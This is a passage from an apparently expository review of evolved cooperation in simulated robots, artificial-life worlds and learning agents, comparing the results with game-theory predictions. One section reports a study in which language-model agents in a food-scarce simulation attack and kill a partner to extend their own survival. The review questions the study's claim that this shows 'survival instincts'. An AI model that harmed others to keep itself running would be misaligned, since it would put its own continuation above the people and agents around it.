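Results with new opponents support the first view, that reciprocity carries over. Axelrod's genetic algorithm and Harper and colleagues' much larger searches both produced many strategies that open with cooperation and retaliate against defection. Changes in payoffs challenge this view more. Reciprocity lasts only while the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is high enough, and Stewart and Plotkin describe a plausible process by which the evolving population itself lowers that ratio.

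Axelrod's exploiters and the handshakes fit the second view best, since both are narrowly adapted to the conditions that selected them. But a pure heuristic view gives no reason to expect one machine to place in the top five under four different sets of rules. Breadth of training explains that result better, because training with noise exposed the machine to histories that its twin never encountered.

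The handshakes are also the hardest result for the third view to explain. Knight and colleagues used 150 opponents from the same library as Harper and colleagues, so lack of variety cannot explain why two of their three machines turned against outsiders. The difference lay in what selection rewarded. A strategy selected for total payoff gains by cooperating with a stranger, no matter how much the stranger gains. In the takeover contests, every stranger was a rival for the same places, and helping it raised its chance of reproducing. Varied partners therefore seem to produce broad cooperation only if selection rewards a high payoff rather than a higher payoff than the partner's.

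None of these experiments tests a single agent across a range of payoffs. Such a test requires an agent that takes the payoffs as input, as a language model does when its prompt states them.

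## Simulated robots that must find, reach and help a partner

In a matrix game, cooperating takes no ability, because a strategy only has to output C and the program delivers the benefit. A robot has to detect that its partner needs help, drive there without crashing and then provide the help. Experiments with simulated robots therefore test whether results from the games still hold when cooperation takes skill. They test prediction transfer, because the robots evolve in the richer world from the start rather than receiving a strategy from a game.

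### Evolving a controller

The usual method is neuroevolution. A small neural network connects the robot's sensors to its wheels. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and the list of weights is the robot's genome. Researchers evolve these weights much as Axelrod evolved his strings of letters, starting from random values and scoring each robot by the food it collects. A run lasts hundreds or thousands of generations.

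Harper and colleagues also evolved neural networks, but those only chose between two moves. A robot's network sets wheel speeds, and no single weight stands for "cooperate." A mutation that steers a robot toward its partner may also steer it away from food. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, considers this bottom-up modeling of interacting bodies valuable for testing and generating hypotheses but seriously limited for deeper questions about evolution.

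### Foraging pairs that get stuck

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, started from a puzzle in biology. Game theory suggests that reciprocity should be widespread, but researchers have demonstrated relatively few cases outside humans, such as food sharing among vampire bats. Most cooperation among other animals occurs between relatives or between partners with a common interest. Some field researchers reply that reciprocity is hard to demonstrate and that biologists should define it less literally than the models do. André and Nolfi accept this but still regard reciprocity as marginal outside humans.

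In the simulation, two robots foraged in a small arena and gained a point for each food item. Now and then a robot got stuck and changed color. Without help, it broke free at the same slow rate at which it got stuck, so it spent about half its time unable to eat. If its partner came within a centimeter and stayed there, the stuck robot broke free five times faster, but the partner lost foraging time. Each pair stayed the same throughout a trial.

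The first robots had no memory. They evolved to seek out and free a stuck partner when André and Nolfi paired each robot with copies of itself, but helping almost disappeared when the paired robots were unrelated. The best of the unrelated robots had a helping rate of 0.006, well below the 0.042 that they reached by accident when the partner was invisible. They had evolved to avoid a stuck partner, probably because a robot that hits a motionless object has trouble getting away from it.

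André and Nolfi then added a "memory neuron," an input that gave the share of past occasions on which the partner had helped. This meant robots could have evolved something like tit-for-tat, but none did in ten runs of 2,000 generations with unrelated partners. The robots became efficient foragers and rarely helped, however often their partner had helped them.

The experiment's design could have caused this failure if the network could not produce conditional helping, or if conditional helping brought no benefit. To check, André and Nolfi bred reciprocators artificially. They set the memory input to 0 or 1 at random, rewarded helping when it was 1 and penalized helping when it was 0. After 1,500 generations they had a robot that foraged well and helped only partners with a good record, so the network could produce conditional helping. They also bred a selfish robot and an unconditional helper,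 and measured how well each type did with each partner.

| Robot | With a selfish partner | With a helper | With a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Nobody chose these payoffs. They came from the time robots spent eating, stuck or helping, yet the selfish robot and the helper turn out to be in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 205, R = 198, P = 152 and S = 132. If a share p of the population are reciprocators and pairs form at random, a reciprocator earns more than a selfish robot when

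173p + 147(1 − p) > 160p + 152(1 − p),

which means p must be greater than 5/18, or about 28%. (André and Nolfi give 27%.) The same calculation for tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and w = 0.9, gives only about 6%.

Reciprocity could still become established when it was easy to produce. André and Nolfi simulated populations in which a single mutation could turn any of the three types into any other. Populations of 100 cycled between cooperation and defection, much as García and van Veelen describe, while populations of 10,000 settled into a mix of mostly reciprocators. Reciprocity also persisted in evolving robot populations when André and Nolfi kept adding about one bred reciprocator per generation. The game had correctly predicted that reciprocity would last once it existed, but not that the robots would never evolve it on their own.

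### Fifteen mutations from a selfish robot

To find out why, André and Nolfi looked at the few robots in the evolved populations that helped conditionally. All had low fitness. Some neglected food because they were too attracted to their partner, some collided with their partner and could not separate, and others were slow to help. The bred reciprocator balanced attention to its partner against foraging, which requires many well-matched weights.

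They then bred reciprocators again, this time also rewarding similarity to the selfish robot. The resulting 62 reciprocators differed from the selfish robot in 25 weights on average, and the closest differed in 15. By comparison, always-defect and tit-for-tat differ in three entries in the table of memory-one strategies.

Fifteen changes are not many in themselves. Each weight consisted of eight binary digits, each with a 1% chance of flipping, so a typical offspring already carried about fifteen mutations, but these were random. Complex abilities normally evolve because partial versions are useful. For example, a robot that finds food slightly better eats slightly more, and selection can build on that. But reciprocating slightly better gains a robot nothing among selfish partners, because they don't return its help. Selection favors reciprocators only once they are common, and until then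 it removes the clumsy versions that might have led to good ones.

Evolution is path-dependent in such a case. Its outcome depends on the steps available from the starting point as well as on which outcomes would be stable. Axelrod assumed in his ratchet argument that a small cluster of competent reciprocators could appear, but this was the hardest step in the robots' evolution.

André and Nolfi tried two ways around the barrier. They started ten populations with unconditional helpers, hoping they would become selective, but helping declined before they did. In ten other populations, robots met a copy of themselves half the time for 1,000 generations and only unrelated partners after that. Axelrod and Hamilton had suggested that reciprocity could begin this way, with helpfulness serving as a sign of kinship. This second approach failed because the robots didn't differ enough in helpfulness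 for it to be such a sign.

Fifteen is the shortest distance André and Nolfi found, and a shorter path may exist. Ten populations of 100 robots are also a small sample compared with a natural species that has millions of years to evolve. In other respects the experiment made reciprocity easy, because the robots didn't need to recognize individuals, a stuck partner changed color, and the simulation handled memory for them. André and Nolfi accept that reciprocity has evolved in some species. They suggest it may begin where individuals already cooperate to some extent for selfish reasons and benefit more from cooperating when their partner does too, but they did not test this.

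### Hunting together without a temptation to defect

Reciprocity has to overcome a temptation to defect as well as a lack of skill. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, removed the temptation by using the stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone for a small reward or join a partner to catch a stag for a large one. Nobody gains by letting down a partner who is hunting a stag, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing.

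Each simulated robot earned 50 for catching a hare and 500 for catching a stag with its partner. If all hunts take equally long, hunting stags earns more than hunting hares when over a tenth of potential partners also hunt stags. In a population of twenty, three stag hunters are enough, and three can easily appear by chance when a single gene determines which prey to hunt. But the robots had to evolve both a preference for stags and a way for two hunters to reach the same one. The table shows results for populations that began as hare hunters, with thirty runs per condition and eighteen prey unless stated otherwise.

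| Condition | Result in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| One gene decides which prey to hunt | All switched to stags |
| Robots with unrelated partners | Stag hunting evolved in one, at under 30% of prey |
| Robots paired with copies of themselves | Four became cooperative; in two more, over 75% of prey were stags |
| Unrelated robots, 50 points for a stag caught alone | Two switched completely; in three more, over half of prey were stags |
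| Unrelated robots, six prey | In nine, over 30% of prey were stags |
| Unrelated robots, thirty prey | Cooperation did not evolve |

Cooperative hunting evolved in 20% of runs with related partners and 3% with unrelated ones. A mutant that prefers stags can succeed while stag hunters are still rare if it is paired with its own copy, because the copy has the same preference. Most runs with related partners still failed, which suggests that coordination is a separate barrier. Scarcer prey probably made coordination easier by making two hunters more likely to end up at the same animal by accident. The successful robots circled each other as they moved, so each kept the other in view while both approached a stag.

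Bernard, Bredeche and André later found, in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* (2020), that this habit could also help a population leave a poor equilibrium. They replaced hares with boars, which, like stags, took two hunters to catch but were worth 125 each instead of 250. When the arena held one animal of each kind, none of the 30 populations that had evolved to hunt boars switched to hunting stags. With nine of each, 12 switched. When mutation could also duplicate a robot's network, so that partners could take different roles, pairs evolved a leader and a follower, and 22 populations switched.

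With more prey, the robots had to react to each other to agree on one animal out of eighteen. A mutation in one robot therefore changed the behavior of both. Suppose a mutant chooses a stag 10% of the time. If its partner goes for a boar regardless, the mutant earns an average of 0.9 × 125 = 112.5 per hunt, less than the 125 of an ordinary boar hunter. If its partner always follows, it earns 0.1 × 250 + 0.9 × 125 = 137.5. Selection can then favor even a slight preference for stags and strengthen it gradually. The gradual route matters because perfect stag hunters hardly ever arise in one step. There were none among 100,000 random mutants of a boar hunter.

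A richer world therefore made cooperation easier here, which counts against any general claim that realism prevents it. Bernard, Bredeche and André expect the same principle to apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but this is untested. It is also less obvious in that game, because a partner who follows a lead can be exploited.

### Where evolved robots match the theory

A different prediction held up very well in robots. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that altruism toward relatives spreads when

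rb > c,

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for copies and 0 for unrelated individuals. The rule has the same form as the condition for tit-for-tat, w ≥ c/b, with relatedness in place of the chance of another round.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward. The researchers evolved twenty populations for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b). Altruism became common whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, the level of altruism drifted, as Hamilton's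 rule predicts.

This happened even though the robots' genetics were complex. Hamilton's original derivation assumes that genes have small, separate effects, but in these robots many single mutations had large effects, and in almost 60% of the cases tested, a mutation's effect depended on another gene.

However, a single network output still determined whether a robot shared, so the robot didn't have to find or reach anyone. The benefit of sharing also didn't depend on how many others shared, so selection could favor a small increase in sharing from the first generation. The robots couldn't remember past interactions, so the experiment tested kin selection, not reciprocity.

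The button is probably not the whole explanation. André and Nolfi's robots evolved to help their own copies even though they had to find and reach those copies first. Difficult behavior can evolve if selection already favors an imperfect version of it, as it does when a robot clumsily rescues a copy of itself.

Earlier experiments by the same group support this reading. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, robots foraged for small tokens that one robot could push alone and large ones that took at least two. A small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it, while a large one rewarded the whole group. As Winfield recounts, robots learned to push together when all the tokens were large, so they were capable of teamwork. When the arena held both sizes, related robots cooperated on the large tokens, but unrelated robots went for the small ones, which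 rewarded them more.

### Choosing a partner instead of punishing one

An animal that can leave a poor partner may not need to retaliate. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, studied when the option to leave leads to cooperation. Their simulated individuals had no bodies to control. One evolved network ranked the available resource patches, taking account of who was there and how cooperative they had been, and another decided how much to invest in cooperation.

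On a patch with the ideal number of individuals, an individual who invests x while the others invest an average of y earns 5x + 5y − x²/2. Everyone earns 37.5 if all invest 5, and 50 if all invest 10. This creates a dilemma, because an individual who invests 5 among partners who invest 10 earns 62.5, more than the 50 it would earn by matching them. The networks couldn't adjust their investment to what partners did, so cooperation could only come from partner choice.

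With 100 individuals and an ideal group size of two, cooperation evolved only when there were at least 50 patches. With fewer, every patch was overcrowded and an extra partner was a disadvantage, so individuals gained nothing by attracting partners. When the ideal group size was three or more, cooperation did not evolve at any number of patches tested. Earlier models of partner choice had assumed that individuals needed only to find a partner. Ecoffet and colleagues think the additional need for a resource explains why partner choice seems to play no part when animals such as lions and chimpanzees hunt in groups. This need also offers a second explanation for why conditional cooperation is rare in nature, one that doesn't depend on how many mutations it requires to evolve.

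A cooperative solution may be beneficial and still be hard for a learning method to find. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021), Ecoffet, André and colleagues had a single learner look for a partner among many, most of them unwilling to cooperate in the harder conditions. The best policy was to invest heavily and wait for a partner who did the same. An evolutionary search method, which compared the results of whole episodes, did equally well however rare willing partners were. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts a network step by step in the direction that seems to raise reward, did much worse as willing partners became rarer, even though the learner still met as many of them per episode. According to a project summary by the French research agency ANR, partner choice also produced socially optimal cooperation in swarm robots, again under specific conditions.

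### Moving an evolved network unchanged

None of these experiments tests whether an agent evolved in a matrix game would cooperate in a simulated world. There seems to be no published experiment that evolves a network in a matrix game and then moves it unchanged into such a world, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. The practical obstacle is that a network evolved this way, like Axelrod's strings of letters, cannot steer a robot.

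*Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes the nearest case. Two robots had evolved to search for food and signal to each other in a flat, simplified arena. Montes-Gonzalez ran the same networks in a three-dimensional simulator with friction and collisions, and had to correct how sensor readings and motor commands passed between the networks and the new bodies. Even so, one robot reached the food from only one of thirty starting positions, and the other never reached it. Giving the weaker robot its signaling partner's position did not get it to the food either, so poor navigation was probably a larger problem than a lost signal.

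In a companion preprint, *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026), Montes-Gonzalez let such robots evolve for another 150 generations in the three-dimensional world. The two then reached the food in 49.8% and 71.2% of trials, but switching off the signal made no detectable difference to either figure. Because the robots in both preprints share a goal, the experiments test whether a skill transfers, not whether a willingness to cooperate does.

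An experiment could separate those two by giving the robot a hand-built controller for driving, foraging and rescuing, and letting a network from the repeated prisoner's dilemma decide only whether to help. André and Nolfi's setup would suit this because its memory neuron resembles the running totals of cooperation that Harper and colleagues' networks take as input. Helping would again be a yes-or-no choice, but what the robot loses and gains by it would depend on the simulated world instead of a payoff table.

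## Artificial-life worlds that have no payoff matrix

André and Nolfi decided in advance how one robot could help another. Many artificial-life researchers set no task and assign no scores. They write rules for energy, space and reproduction, fill a simulated world with simple agents, and see which behavior spreads. In most of these worlds, an agent dies when it runs out of energy and can reproduce, with mutations, when it has enough. The value of an act depends on these rules and on what the other agents are doing.

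### Recognizing cooperation without a payoff matrix

In a matrix game, one move is labelled "cooperate," but in an artificial-life world the researcher has to work out whether an act such as handing over energy or leaving a patch of food is cooperation. Researchers usually judge this by fitness, the number of descendants an individual can expect. An act counts as help if it raises the recipient's fitness, and as altruism if it also lowers the actor's own. Researchers can measure these effects directly, or remove the act from the world and see what changes.

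In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents on a 100-by-100 grid, each with its own small neural network. Agents could move, eat plants, reproduce, and feed the agent in front of them by giving up 20 units of energy, the amount in one plant. Agents younger than 100 time steps were infants and could not reproduce.

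Feeding transfers energy without creating any, but the same 20 units can matter more to one agent than to another. An agent that acts at every step uses 1.1 units a step, so an infant with 10 units left has about nine steps to live, and a gift of 20 extends this to about 27. A parent with 150 units drops to 130, still far above the 85 it needs to reproduce. The gift helps the infant more than it hurts the parent, although the program doesn't assign a value to either effect.

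Taylor-Davies and colleagues first ran the world without the feeding action. They made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from a plant, or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. As expected, fewer infants survived to adulthood. The researchers then restored feeding and estimated its benefit by comparing the lifespans of fed and unfed infants. The difference was larger in the harsher worlds.

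That estimate is probably too high. An infant that dies early has little time to receive food, so fed infants would tend to live longer even if the food did nothing. Blocking a random half of the feedings would give a less biased estimate.

The researchers also needed to know whether parents were choosing their own young or just feeding whoever was nearby. They defined selectivity as

(feedings of own offspring ÷ all feedings) − (times facing own offspring ÷ times facing any agent).

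If 60% of an agent's feedings go to its offspring, and its offspring are in front of it 40% of the time, its selectivity is 0.2. An agent that fed everyone it faced would score zero.

### Parasites and neighbors in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first such worlds, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its inhabitants are short computer programs that copy themselves. They compete for processor time, which serves as energy, and for space in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. When the memory is about 80% full, the operating system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that cause the most errors. The programs mutate through random changes to their instructions.

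Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written to debug the simulator and which could only copy itself. A program can't overwrite its neighbors, but it can read and run their code, and programs that depended on this soon evolved. One mutation caused a program to treat the middle of its code as the end, so its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the part that does the copying. They could still reproduce by running the copying code of a full-length program nearby.

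These parasites did not directly harm their hosts, but they competed for the same space and were smaller, which was an advantage in runs that favored small programs. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find copying code and died off, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts evolved immunity, which some parasites then evolved to get around. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran their copying code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, driving the parasites to extinction.

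The survivors were closely related, and among them Ray found 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only in groups. After making a copy, such a program has to return to its own beginning, but its jump instruction searches for a marker that occurs at the end of its code. The return works only if a similar program lies just before it in memory, because the jump then lands on the end of that neighbor and execution continues into the program's own beginning.

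Ray describes this as cooperation. The neighbor is necessary, but it is less clear that the neighbor gives anything up, because each program has its own processor and the neighbor only has to contain the right marker in the right place. Ray thinks selection favored the arrangement because it let programs be 24% shorter than the ancestor. By the fitness criterion, the arrangement looks like mutual dependence with little or no altruism.

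This cooperation could still be exploited. Programs of just 27 instructions evolved to exploit it. They sat between two cooperating neighbors and intercepted the jump from one to the other. They then gave the jumping program their own location and size, so that it copied them instead of itself. Cooperating populations also get invaded in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Tierra had no predefined options to cooperate or cheat.

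### Inherited markers and the supply of food

Tierra's programs have no counterpart in game theory, which makes it hard to say whether a game would have predicted them. *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (Turchin and Burtsev, 2006) presents a world where the comparison is easier. The evolution blog The Panda's Thumb describes it in detail in *Hawks, Doves, Ravens and Starlings* (2006). Agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 cells that received food at regular intervals. Each had a one-layer neural network that linked what it sensed to what it did. At the start, agents could only move toward food, eat it and divide. Any other behavior had to come from mutations that connected a sense to an action.

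Each agent also carried a string of ten numbers inherited from its parent. In some runs, agents could sense how much another agent's string differed from their own, which roughly indicated whether the two belonged to the same lineage.

When agents could not sense these markers, three strategies evolved, all of which game theorists had already described. Hawks attacked agents in neighboring cells and took their resources. Doves never attacked and fled from others. "Bourgeois" agents stayed in one cell and attacked only agents that entered it. The bourgeois strategy was viable only where a cell had enough food to support an agent that never left, and there it came to dominate.

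Cooperation appeared when agents carried markers that others could detect. A new kind of dove used energy to move out of a cell that held others of its lineage, which left them the food. "Ravens" also made way for their own kind but attacked outsiders. "Starlings" lived together in one cell and jointly attacked intruders, as real starlings mob a hawk. Starlings evolved only where a cell could feed several agents at once. Ravens could evolve in poorer cells, where cooperation consisted of keeping out of relatives' way.

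Hawks, doves and bourgeois agents appeared in a world where nobody had listed them as options, which is good evidence of prediction transfer. Turchin and Burtsev present the result as an extension of game theory. A two-player game could not have predicted the starlings, because their defense takes a group. Their cooperation resembles the handshakes that Knight and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma, since in both cases agents cooperate with their own kind and attack or exploit others.

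### How accurately to aim a gift

A marker is useful only if those who carry it also cooperate. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) studied this problem in Avida, a later world of self-copying programs. The 3,600 programs lived on a grid and could pick up instructions for donating energy to one of their eight neighbors. Each donation took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50.

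The researchers added a "neutral" instruction that did nothing, to measure how often programs would run an instruction that selection ignored. In fifty runs, programs evolved to donate to their parents and offspring nearly 100 times each, the most the rules allowed. When they could donate only to random neighbors, they did so less often than they ran the neutral instruction. Selection was therefore working against indiscriminate giving, even though offspring were born close to their parents. One likely reason is that neighbors compete for the same cells, so a gift to an unrelated neighbor may help it displace the giver's offspring.

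In the next runs, the programs could also donate to any neighbor whose code was at least 85% the same as their own. They used this option about 90 times each and donated to kin fewer than 10 times. Overall similarity was a better guide than kinship to whether a neighbor would carry the same instructions, because offspring in Avida have two parents and may not inherit the instruction to donate. In the earlier runs, about 35% of gifts to kin had gone to programs that were less than 85% similar to the donor.

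Programs can also test directly whether a neighbor donates. Biologists call this a green-beard mechanism, after a thought experiment in which one gene gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others with green beards. When Clune and colleagues let programs donate to any neighbor that had made at least one such donation, selection still favored donating to similar neighbors, even though that test is less direct. A program that donated once qualified for as many gifts as one that donated 100 times, so selection did not favor giving more. Selection favored the green-beard mechanism only when a program had to make all 100 donations to qualify, or when different beard colors reliably showed how much each program gave.

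Similar trade-offs arise with more extreme sacrifices. *Suicidal selection* (2019) used Avida to study single-celled organisms that die for the benefit of their kin. If the organisms count too many others as kin, cheats that never sacrifice themselves collect the benefits, but if they count too few, mutants that carry the gene for self-sacrifice miss out on those benefits.

In Avida, a signal had to show how altruistic a partner was, not only that it was altruistic. This matters for the Bayesian Reciprocator, which helps players it takes to be like itself.

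### Feeding the young and sparing the food

In most evolutionary experiments, the program resets the world after every generation. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed the resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, so agents inherited whatever their ancestors had left behind. Thousands of agents foraged on a grid of 200 by 400 cells for a million time steps. New food grew near existing food, so a population that ate everything could starve its descendants. In three of the five runs, the population eventually collapsed.

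Hamon and colleagues analyzed one of the surviving runs in detail. Early on, food was plentiful and most agents kept moving. As food ran short, more agents began to stay beside a patch, eating only now and then while the food around them spread. An agent that waits may simply be saving food for itself, though its behavior looks like the solution to a social dilemma in which each person gains by taking more from a common resource but all do better if everyone holds back. The researchers did not measure how much an agent's restraint helped its neighbors, and they left open whether the restraint evolved because it helped the agent's offspring.

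The researchers then moved fifty evolved agents, unchanged, into small "lab" worlds where food did not regrow, so waiting beside it no longer produced more. This is one of the few tests of agent transfer in artificial life. Nine of the fifty still ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce, as the heuristic view predicts, although with fifty separate tests a few such results could arise by chance.

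The agents' restraint changed when others joined them. When the researchers let agents reproduce in a lab world rich in food, the group ate more as soon as newcomers appeared, then slowed down again and spread out.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues used the same kind of world to study the feeding of infants. Each offspring's network was a copy of its parent's with small random changes, so relatedness was close to 1. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts feeding whenever the benefit to the infant exceeds the cost to the parent. They ran twenty simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting. Agents fed others more often and more selectively where being fed did more to extend an infant's lifespan. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and about 12% of the variation in selectivity. The effect is in the direction the rule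 predicts, but the fit is much looser than Waibel and colleagues found in robots, where the experimenters set the costs and benefits themselves.

Two other experiments tested how help reached kin. In one, agents could no longer tell which infants were their own. In the other, offspring were born at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it more. Agents could still see which others were infants, so when offspring were born beside their parents, a parent that fed the nearest infant would often have fed its own without recognizing it.

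### Language models in a world with little food

Programs like these start with almost no abilities, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about sharing and violence from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. The prompt described how much energy each action used and the options to share energy, reproduce, or attack and kill others to take their energy, but included no instruction to survive.

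When food was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without being told to. Over 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini mostly tried to reproduce and shared little. To test the effect of scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift. In half of the conditions, one extra sentence in the prompt told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

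| Model | Attacks | Shares | Attacks, "game" prompt | Shares, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences between models are striking, but the samples are probably small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have attacked in five trials with one prompt and in one trial with the other. Masumori and Ikegami also swap the two results for Gemini 2.5 Flash at one point in their text.

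They conclude that these models have survival instincts and that larger models are more aggressive. The claim about size doesn't fit the table well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. To support the claim about survival instincts, they argue that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game because its aggression had been genuine. It is at least as plausible that GPT-4o was continuing whichever kind of story the prompt suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved the same way with both prompts, so neither explanation covers every model.

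The scarcity test is also weaker evidence about cooperation than it seems. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit a step, so each has about 20 steps to live. Killing the other raises this to about 40 and takes away the victim's 20. A gift of 5 units transfers 5 steps of life from the giver to the recipient. Since no food ever appears, the two cannot increase their total time, so the situation is not a social dilemma. It tests whether a model will kill or make a sacrifice. However, the agents had no way of knowing that food would never appear, and in many trials they searched for it together until both died.

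Nothing evolved in this experiment either, since the models' weights stayed fixed. It tested how models released in 2024 and 2025 carry dispositions from earlier training into a new world. Their behavior is weak evidence of what would spread in a population of language models that had to compete for energy over many generations.

### Why reciprocity is missing

In the evolving populations described here, agents cooperated with relatives, with agents that had a similar marker or similar code, or with whichever agents were next to them. None of these populations produced anything like tit-for-tat, although most work on matrix games explains cooperation by direct reciprocity.

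Reciprocity had no chance to evolve in most of these worlds, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it can't. The agents that fed infants had no memory, and neither did the one-layer networks of Turchin and Burtsev. Avida's programs could favor neighbors that made donations, but they had no instruction for repaying a neighbor that had donated to them. Hamon and colleagues' agents had memory, but they could only move and eat, so they had no way to reward or punish a particular neighbor. The language-model agents could remember their last three steps and see who had attacked them. One gave an earlier attack by its partner as a reason for attacking, but a single example of revenge is weak evidence of a strategy.

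Cooperation through kin selection also gets started more easily, as it did among André and Nolfi's robots. In a harsh world, a parent that feeds its young leaves more descendants than one that doesn't, even if it feeds them clumsily and only occasionally.

Someone who applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world might correctly predict cooperation and still be wrong about who would receive it and what would make it stop. The condition for tit-for-tat, w ≥ c/b, depends on the chance of meeting again because the partner's future help makes up for what the helper gives up. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world, an infant never has to help its parent in return, however long the two stay together. Moving birthplaces apart reduced feeding of kin, and the game has no variable for that distance.

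### Whether the physics is a hidden payoff matrix

A skeptic could say that these worlds do have a payoff matrix, which the designer has spread across many rules. Avida supports this objection, because Clune and colleagues chose a cost of 5 and a benefit of 50, and they report that the results held only if the benefit was at least about three times the cost. Taylor-Davies and colleagues supplied a feeding action and decided how much energy a plant contains. Even Ray wrote that Tierra's operating system and instruction set determine which relationships between programs are possible.

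The objection is right that the designer's choices limit what can evolve. Turchin and Burtsev's agents never hunted in packs, probably because they had no action that would let them travel together. But a payoff matrix also lists every possible move and fixes the value of every combination before play begins. Tierra's rules fix the processor time an instruction uses, but they don't fix the payoff of parasitism. A parasite's success depends on how many hosts are within reach, which changes as parasites multiply and hosts become immune. Ray argued that evolving creatures would find ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of, and the parasites and cheats that evolved in Tierra support his argument.

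A researcher can still work out a payoff matrix afterwards, as André and Nolfi did by pairing their evolved robots and counting the food. This requires knowing which strategies to compare, and the payoffs are valid only while the rest of the population stays the same. A matrix for Tierra's first programs would have had only one row, for a program that copies itself.

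## Learning agents in dilemmas spread over space and time

With agents trained by reinforcement learning, as in artificial-life worlds, researchers have to work out afterwards which acts count as cooperation. Suppose an agent on a small map can only step, turn or fire a beam. A step to the left might be part of leaving apples for another player or part of an attack, so only the agent's policy, the complete rule that turns its observations into actions, can be cooperative or uncooperative.

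### From policies to a payoff matrix

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed how to recover a payoff matrix from such behavior. A researcher chooses a measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-off values. Policies that score below the lower value count as cooperative, and those above the higher value count as defecting. Policies in between count as neither, because cooperation in these worlds is usually a matter of degree.

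The researcher then pairs two cooperative policies, two defecting ones, and one of each. Their average rewards over whole episodes fill in R, P, S and T. Leibo and colleagues call the result an empirical payoff matrix. The world is a sequential social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

Players have a reason to defect out of greed if T > R, and out of fear if P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, Chicken only greed, and the stag hunt only fear. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer collection of test worlds, uses a version of this comparison for many players, which compares what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators.

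### Two worlds with the same matrix

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back some time after they are taken. Players can also fire a beam that removes the other player for a while after two hits. This earns no points directly but leaves all the apples to the attacker, so Leibo and colleagues used the rate of firing as their measure of defection. Each player learned independently, treating the other as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps, players fired often where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, but mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful.

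In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one of them touches it, each wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Some found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues took policies trained under the most peaceful and the most hostile conditions and paired them under many other conditions. In Gathering, most of the conditions that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with Chicken and the stag hunt. Someone with only the payoff matrix would therefore often make the same prediction for both environments.

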